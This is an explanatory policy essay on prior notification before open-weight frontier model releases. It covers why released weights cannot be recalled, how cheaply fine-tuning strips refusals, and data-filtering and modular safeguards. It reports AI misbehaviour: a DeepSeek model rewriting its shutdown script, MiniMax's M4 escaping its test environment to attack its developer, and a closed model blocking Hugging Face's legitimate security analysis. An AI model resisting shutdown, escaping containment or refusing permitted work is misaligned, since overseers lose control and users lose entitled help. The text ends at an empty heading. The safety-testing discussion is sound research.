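# Prior notification before releasing open-weight frontier models

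## What is an open-weight release, and what would notice before one involve?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, as a file that anyone may download. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish models this way, and the strongest trail the best systems on sale by only a few months. People in every country can copy the file within hours, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Prior notification would mean telling a named recipient, most often a government office, that such a release is coming and what it will contain. Whether anyone should have to give that notice, and whether it is worth much without a power to delay or refuse the release, became pressing questions in the summer of 2026.

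### What a downloader gets

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. The finished numbers are the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review for governments, describes as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, according to Nusca (2026) in *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* The file on Hugging Face, the main public store for AI models, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

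A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and users send it requests without access to its weights. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on machines they control, without an account or monitoring, keep it as long as they like and share copies. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, which may teach it Māori or remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of managing these models to this combination of free modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread.

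People want the weights for the same reasons. After an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and completed the analysis. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts the episode while arguing for mandatory tests of all capable models, so the account does not come from a supporter of unrestricted release.

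The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But people without that hardware can pay a hosting provider for access. Willison counted seven providers selling access to Kimi K3 on the day the weights were released, and Moonshot cannot see what customers of the other hosts do with the model.

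### Open weights are not open source

News reports often call these models "open source", which stretches a term from software. A programmer with a program's source code can read how it works, fix it and rebuild it from scratch. Weights offer less. They are the product of training rather than the instructions for it, and a reader learns very little from looking at trillions of numbers. OECD's *AI openness* divides a model into code, documentation and data, counts the weights as data, and notes that a developer can open each part to a different degree. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also has a definition for AI, which requires the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied one.

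Licences also differ. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any business that sells access to models, and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, releases its models under the permissive MIT licence. Terms like Moonshot's bind cloud companies but don't stop a criminal who has a copy of the model from misusing it.

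The choice of term determines which releases a duty of notice would cover. Tse and colleagues, writing for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, consider a release open even if the weights alone are published. A rule that covered only "open source" models in the strict sense would miss nearly every release that anyone worries about.

### Who publishes them, and what happened in July 2026

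Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The ranking changes quickly. On 20 October, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) put a model from the phone maker Xiaomi first among open models, and by early December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led. American firms are also releasing open-weight models again: Thinking Machines with Inkling, Nvidia with its Nemotron series, Meta with Muse Spark Open, the startup Reflection with Beam and, on 1 December, Amazon with Ergo. The French company Mistral releases them too.

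How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached a given score on a composite index to when an open model with the same score had its weights released. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. In the comparison tables that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, against 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. But on tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, the Kimi model scored 58.6 and Opus scored 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks, and Ergo scores highest among the open models on them, but a gap that wide suggests that public tests overstate how far open models have caught up.

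Only a few open-weight releases are frontier models. According to the OECD, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights. An office that received notice of all of them would have more filings than it could handle.

Kimi K3 turned prior notification from a specialist question into a political one. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. It cost less than the leading American models and beat them in blind tests of front-end coding, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. The announcement gave eleven days' notice that a model near the frontier would leave its maker's control, but there was no agreed procedure for using that time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had observed in February that the industry had no common standard for deciding when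 to release an advanced model's weights.

Much of the reaction in Washington had little to do with safety. Officials accused Moonshot of distillation (training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's), which Moonshot denies, and floated sanctions and emergency powers. Meanwhile, a joint British and American test had found Kimi K3 well below the best closed models at hacking, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign, but he also rejected a ban and asked instead for compulsory safety testing of capable models, open or closed, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, so the remaining options are measures short of a ban.

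### From notice to permission

Those measures range from less to more strict. Suppose a lab has finished a model the size of Kimi K3 and plans to post the weights on 1 March.

The least demanding rule only requires the lab to send a government office a short filing before release. The filing gives the release date, where the model will be uploaded, its size and licence, and an outline of what it can do. The office can brief ministers, alert other agencies and call the lab with questions, but it cannot make the lab answer or change the date. The lab spends a few hours on the form and gives up some secrecy, which matters if a rival learns the date and times its own launch to match. Unless the rule sets a minimum notice period, the lab can file the evening before release and still comply fully.

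A waiting period closes that gap. If the lab must wait thirty days after filing before it uploads the weights, the office has a month to try the hosted version (if the lab sells one), warn the operators of vulnerable systems, ask the lab to reconsider, or look for another legal power that applies. The lab may publish when the thirty days end, even if the office objects.

Waiting makes a model less current by the time its weights are released, and Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If Moonshot had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro for another 29 days, the model would have arrived 93 days behind the closed frontier instead of 64. That would hurt a company that sells itself as nearly as good as the best, especially if it is short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days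 after it unveiled Kimi K3. Publishing the weights let other firms serve the demand. But Moonshot chose to wait eleven days between hosted launch and weights for Kimi K3, and twelve for K3.1 Pro. A short statutory wait that ran alongside the hosted phase would barely affect such a lab, while a lab with no hosted product would bear the full delay.

Assessment requires the lab or an outside tester to examine the model's risks before release and report the findings, but it does not oblige the lab to act on them. It gives the office evidence about the model, whereas a bare filing gives only a date and a description. Moonshot did a little of this voluntarily. It said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro, and it published results from its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,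 2026) reports that a version that kept the material solved 90.5% of tasks, the release version 81% and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. These results would show an official that the precaution had some effect and that the new model was still far more capable of attack than its predecessor. Assessment takes staff and computing time, often requires giving outsiders access, and creates a document that a plaintiff may one day quote.

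Consultation means that the lab must talk to those whom the release may affect before it decides what to do. They might ask it to release the model to vetted users first, train the model to remove a particular skill, or wait until a software maker has fixed a flaw. The lab still makes the decision, but it must listen to them and, under a stricter rule, give its reasons. This is a heavier burden than paperwork because the lab's plans become negotiable. It is also hard to say where the list of people to consult should end, since a release reaches every country.

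Only a licence requirement lets the recipient refuse a release. The 1 March upload would be unlawful without the office's permission, which could come with conditions. The lab's release date, and possibly its whole investment, would then depend on the office's judgement. Just Security proposes a similar licence for the American market, with access only for models that pass tests on cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control. It adds that China already requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering it to the public. Both are permissions to serve a market, and such a licence is weaker for weights than for a hosted service. If the US refused a licence, the model would be kept out of American products, but the weights would remain on servers abroad. A regulator who later withdrew approval could not recall copies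 already downloaded.

A licence that the office must grant on filing works much like notification, except that failure to file becomes an offence and the government already has a process it could use to refuse licences later. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier models internationally, but Brand and Lambert report that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies.

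Notice does not by itself stop a release. In the example, the lab releases the weights on 1 March under plain notification, and it would still release them under a waiting period, an assessment or a consultation, perhaps some weeks later. Any benefit of these weaker requirements comes from what the recipient does with the time and information, and from any rethinking the lab does while it prepares the filing.

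### Who gets told

The ladder doesn't specify who receives the notice, which affects what the notice can contain. A developer that notifies its own government can include test results and known weaknesses in confidence. The American framework of August 2026 is an example of notice to a developer's own government. An interviewee in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism".

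Notice between governments is a separate step from a lab's notice to its own government. If a lab in Beijing tells a Chinese ministry about its release plans, officials in Brasília won't learn of them until the ministry tells them, even though Brazilians will be able to download the model as soon as anyone else. The ministry can share only what the lab has told it, and it may prefer not to tell a rival government what a domestic company can do.

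Developers can also tell defenders, such as software makers and the security teams of banks and hospitals, or tell the public. Developers already give public notice as marketing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the full weights would be out by 4 November. Before the Kimi K3 release, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown clock, a list of features and an offer to send an email once the weights were public. With less than two days to go, 230 people were waiting. Attackers can read such a page too, but they gain little from knowing the release date of a file they cannot yet download. These pages are of limited use to defenders because a security team would want to know which kinds of flaw the model can exploit and how reliably, and a developer has good reason not to publish that on a launch page.

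Knowing the release date also doesn't give a testing body early access to the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute knew when Kimi K3's weights were due and had joined in the quick test of the hosted version. But it planned to run the cyber tests it had used on earlier open-weight models only after the weights were public.

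## Why can a release of weights not be undone?

If the institute's tests had found something alarming a week after the release of Kimi K3, Moonshot could have stopped new downloads from its Hugging Face page by deleting the files. Everyone who had already downloaded them would still have had their copies. How much that matters depends on what people do with those copies and whether many of them can run a model of that size without a host.

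### How copies spread

Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, lists the weights as 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. Nothing technical stops someone who downloads them from uploading them elsewhere. Nobody keeps a register of copies, and outsiders have no way to search for a copy on an office disk.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed 410,100 downloads in under a month. K2-Horizon-375B, released the same day, had 1,200. These figures count requests for files, and one company's servers may download the same model many times, so the number of holders is smaller. But even the less popular release would be very hard to reverse, because someone would have to find every holder and persuade them all to delete the files, and any holder who refused could start the distribution again. Gu (2026) reported for the People's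 Daily, in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*, that the industry ministry in Beijing counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models as a whole.

People also change the files. The most common change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes up less memory but is somewhat less accurate. In February 2026 a Hugging Face user called bartowski repackaged Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 in many sizes for programs that run on personal machines. hapticpaper's *Kimi K2.5 (GGUF imatrix quants)* (2026) recommends these versions to readers who don't want to do the conversion themselves. Kimi K3 can't be shrunk as much this way, because its published files already use only about four and a half bits per weight, while an uncompressed model commonly uses sixteen. In *Do you planning to make distill versions*, a post on the model's discussion page, AsThirtyThree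 asked Moonshot for a version with 14 or 27 billion weights. Another user suggested that the Hugging Face community might make one if Moonshot did not.

Other developers modify or combine released weights to make derivative models. Gu describes Sea-Lion v4, a Singaporean model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia. A derivative can have its own name, page and licence, so it stays online if the original disappears. Casper and colleagues add that derivatives are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour.

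### What the provider of a closed model can still do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues made the comparison. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

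A government can also order a developer to cut off access to a closed model. The news digest gonioai's *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (2026) reported such an order on 12 June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes it as an export control issued three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic had restored both models by 2 July, Fortune (2026) reported. If officials had issued the same order against an open-weight model three days after its release, they could have stopped the developer and the hosts within their jurisdiction, but not the use of copies abroad or of private copies at home that they didn't know about.

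That episode also damaged trust in American closed models. Fortune found that customers, especially in Europe, had concluded that it might be unwise to rely on them for anything essential, and that more American firms were talking about open ones. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, hospitals can keep using it, as can criminals.

After a release, the developer can't recall the model, and nobody monitors its use unless the company running it chooses to. Featherless, which rents out access to Kimi K3, advertises that it keeps no logs of what customers send or receive. Lawful users have good reasons to want that privacy, but it leaves no records to examine after an attack. When people run the model on their own machines, there is no provider to monitor them. Developers can publish filters with the weights to screen requests and answers, but users can leave them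 switched off.

### Refusals and promises

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, usually late in the process. This training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. In 2023, researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without making the model noticeably worse, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

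Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have tried to train refusals that resist removal, but when other teams attacked these methods, the best one withstood only several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* warns that a firm may also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents, and may not notice because standard tests often miss the change.

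A developer can therefore promise that the file it uploads refuses certain requests, but not that the versions in use a month later will. Licence terms can't guarantee this either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* recounts allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models anyway. Thinking Machines, which publishes the Inkling models, states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard, and it based its release decision partly on tests of versions it had trained to comply. An official who receives notice of a release should likewise give little weight to how often the model refuses, and much more to what it can do once it stops refusing.

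### Safeguards that might last

If a model never learns something dangerous, a later user has nothing to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea with biology. They listed terms common in research with possible uses in weapons, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of them to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

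The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. It tested them with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that was harder to pass by guessing, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. The team also tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly wore down the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

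Although ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, it is very little for a determined attacker. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running them for longer would cost little more. They have more hope that a scarcity of suitable text will hold attackers back, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. A filtered model can also still use information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study held when the attacker combined this with fine-tuning.

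A dispute about the main result began in October 2026 with *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Rosati and colleagues retrained the published Deep Ignorance models on the missing subject for 293 steps, three times for each set-up. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training material and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so filtering did seem to slow relearning. But after a preparatory change that took little compute and did not alter its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3%. On questions kept out of the training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from about fifteen percentage points to six. Three short runs are weak evidence against a result that covers 10,000 steps, but they do undermine the assumption that a developer can tell from the missing documents how long relearning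 will take.

Other work suggests that developers can go further than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted subject at intervals during training, using ordinary medical research as a stand-in for that subject. Training the model to match an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. But their model had a billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many.

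There is also one case from outside the laboratory. The developers of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, chose not to give it certain dangerous capabilities. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that NTIA quotes. The developers of two later biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also left out viral data. How well this safeguard resists tampering in biological models was still an open question when *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined it in October.

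Filtering probably works better for some dangers than for others. Thinking Machines suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, so a developer could remove them and lose little else. Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary programming, and attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack without also limiting its ability to defend.

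### Removable modules

A filter also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers, so a developer that wants to serve them has to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic tried to get both models from one training run. They added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a language model. The virology module learned from all of the virology training data, while the shared weights learned from only part of it. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ended up in the module, which the developer could later delete.

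In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module could be kept or deleted, which gave sixteen possible versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering had, with little effect on the rest. The pattern held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between a model with the module and one without it grew with size.

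The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete, which matters because no developer can sort trillions of words perfectly. When the team labelled only half the data, the filtered model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lack as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The modular model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, which is an improvement but still leaves considerable ability in those subjects.

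For an open-weight release, the developer would keep the full model for vetted customers and publish a version without the sensitive modules. It would have to delete those modules from the file, because anyone who downloaded a switched-off module could switch it back on. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic called this research promising, but nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount used on the Deep Ignorance models, and they expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the knowledge.

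A developer has to filter the data before training, months before it has a model to announce. If an official hears of a release thirty days ahead and asks for filtering, the developer would have to start training again. But the developer can remove a module in the last week before release, so if that method works at scale, a late request could still change what the public receives.

### What lasts and what fades

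Copies of a model are of little use to people who cannot run them. The users who asked for a smaller Kimi K3 mentioned machines with 96 to 128 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the weights occupy. Such users can use the model only while someone hosts it, and if the main hosts dropped it, most of its users would lose access. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing service makes a model much less accessible, but they also report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Even if the law required hosts to remove a model, a state agency or criminal group with its own servers could still run its copy. As computing gets cheaper, more people will also be able to run the same file themselves.

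Popularity fades much faster. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reports that Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct had more than 400,000 downloads in a month in the summer of 2025. The collection page Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) later showed 96,300 downloads for that model and 220,000 for its successor, Kimi-K2-Thinking. Small models stay popular longer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, and that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date. The largest models, which matter most for notification, seem to lose their users to newer ones within months.

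A model remains as capable after it loses users, but its marginal risk declines. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. In cybersecurity, some of the danger itself also goes away, because software makers fix the flaws that a model can find. The danger declines less in biology, where Anthropic, in its July statement, expects defences against a new pathogen to take years even in the best case.

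So the copies are permanent, and the developer can never regain the ability to monitor them, correct them or keep their refusals in place. Hosts can stop offering easy access to a model, and its popularity usually fades. Its marginal risk falls mostly because someone has released a stronger model, but the old model is then no safer than before, and the new one cannot be recalled either.

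## What can be found out about a model before its weights are published?

Testers can reasonably evaluate a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring working. People who download a model's weights can remove these safeguards, so an assessment before an open release has to test the model as a hostile user could modify it. It also has to compare that modified version with what people can already download, because the release adds only the difference between them.

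### Testing the version an attacker would use

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. At OpenAI, they tested gpt-oss-120b on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long written questions about biological risk. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts.

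Filters on a hosted service can hide a model's behaviour in the same way. In late November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who tested only the filtered service would have missed the higher rate, which is the one that applies to the model people download.

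An official with access only to the hosted version can try to bypass the model's refusals but cannot retrain it. To test a retrained version, the official needs the developer to hand over the weights early or allow fine-tuning on its own servers. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning under the name Tinker. The company accepts that this access allows worse misuse than an ordinary hosted service does, and the access is useful to testers because it lets them check for that misuse.

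### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for judging the marginal risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The group of twenty-five included academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all writing in a personal capacity. Some of them had urged governments to consider marginal risk in an earlier policy brief.

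*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, sets out a six-step method for assessing how much risk releasing a model's weights would add. If the concern is that a new model will help criminals break into hospital networks, the assessor first specifies who would attack, with what skills, and how the model would help. The second and third steps are to establish the risk that exists without open models (how often such attacks succeed today) and the defences hospitals already have. The fourth is to present evidence of how much the released weights would add to that risk. The last two are to judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

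Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They reviewed the evidence available in early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. They expected the risk to change as models and defences changed, so their paper is not evidence that a model released today has low marginal risk.

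The method's result also depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and a closed model is a difficult one to use. If attackers can already trick a closed model into helping them, publishing weights of equal ability may add little risk at first. But the closed model's provider can fix the weakness or close the attackers' accounts, and that no longer helps much once equivalent weights are public. OpenAI partly accounted for this with gpt-oss. Because it could do so little after the release, it gave more weight than in earlier launches to what the model would add to existing technology.

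### How strong an attacker to imitate

Testers have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues chose one with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on it.

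The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The team first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did as well as before on a test of advanced science. An attacker with little money could do this too, but teaching the model to be more dangerous was expensive.

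For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and trained it on specialist questions, some of them developed with outside experts. Early trials showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. To close that gap, the team had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into published protocols and then trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, the team trained the model on high-school and college-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system. The team kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

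The team then compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers might extract from a closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point better on the fourth. It also did worse than human experts at debugging protocols and worse than o3 at hacking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models at biology.

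OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the decision to release on two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score. That comparison used the model before any hostile fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

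One acknowledged flaw in the study is that OpenAI gave the hostile training only to its own model and left the three rivals as they were. This probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to dangerous capabilities, so the error favours caution in deciding whether to release it. But an assessor would want a baseline of how dangerous the rivals could become after the same training, and the study doesn't provide one. The available rivals also changed during the work. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after it had finished its analysis.

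OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Reducing the training data on a subject evidently limits a model's knowledge much less than removing that data, as Deep Ignorance did with much smaller models.

Thinking Machines imitated a weaker attacker when it assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, but it looked for more kinds of harm. Its internal tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testing both what the models knew and whether they could use it. The second covered ordinary misuse, including cases where a model operates other software. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, to see whether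 the models could tell them apart.

Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons knowledge and hacking skills. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of them found that Inkling would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

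Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and stayed comparable to other open-weight models. The company does not describe adding specialist training in biology and hacking, as OpenAI did. Its result therefore covers an attacker who removes the refusals but does no specialist training. That may be enough for a model behind the frontier, since someone with a million dollars to spend would presumably start with a stronger model.

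Thinking Machines also saw that a model can match existing ones on every dangerous skill and still make those skills easier to use, for instance because it is cheaper to run or handles images. The company says it considered this before release, but its post doesn't give the scores or name the models it compared Inkling with, so readers cannot check its judgement.

### A separate approval for weights

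OpenAI and Thinking Machines each explained how they had judged one release, while DeepSeek published rules on 3 December 2026 for judging all its future releases. These rules are DeepSeek's own policy, separate from China's registration for open releases, which DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax completed in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

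Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model as a hosted service does not cover publishing its weights. Before publishing them, DeepSeek has to test the model without the service's safeguards in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with two baselines, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it to one of three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), overall benchmark rankings do not affect the tier. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptionally capable in one dangerous area can therefore face the strictest rules.

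| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, thought about a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
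| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

DeepSeek's red lines for open-sourcing models mark the risks it will not accept. If a model crosses one, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

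DeepSeek's own staff make these decisions. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them, and each future model card must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin, so outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how wide it was.

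### When the tests find something

MiniMax launched its M4 model as a hosted service in the same week. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, slightly fewer than Kimi K3, and MiniMax places it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports MiniMax's claim that, during training and testing, M4 broke peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported break, found numerous serious flaws in open-source code, and combined vulnerabilities to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure.

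MiniMax responded by strengthening its internal security. It also restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and reserved them for a limited number of Chinese research institutions. It still plans to release the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, and it expects that work to take only a few weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

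How long the restrictions last after that depends on whether the published weights lack the skills or MiniMax has only added filters and refusals. The outside evaluators can tell which is the case only if they fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

M4 is also an awkward case for rules that become strictest at the closed frontier. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* that MiniMax concedes M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models. If M4 is also well behind them in hacking, DeepSeek's scheme would place it in the middle tier, even though it had attacked its own developer's systems.

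### What later users may draw out

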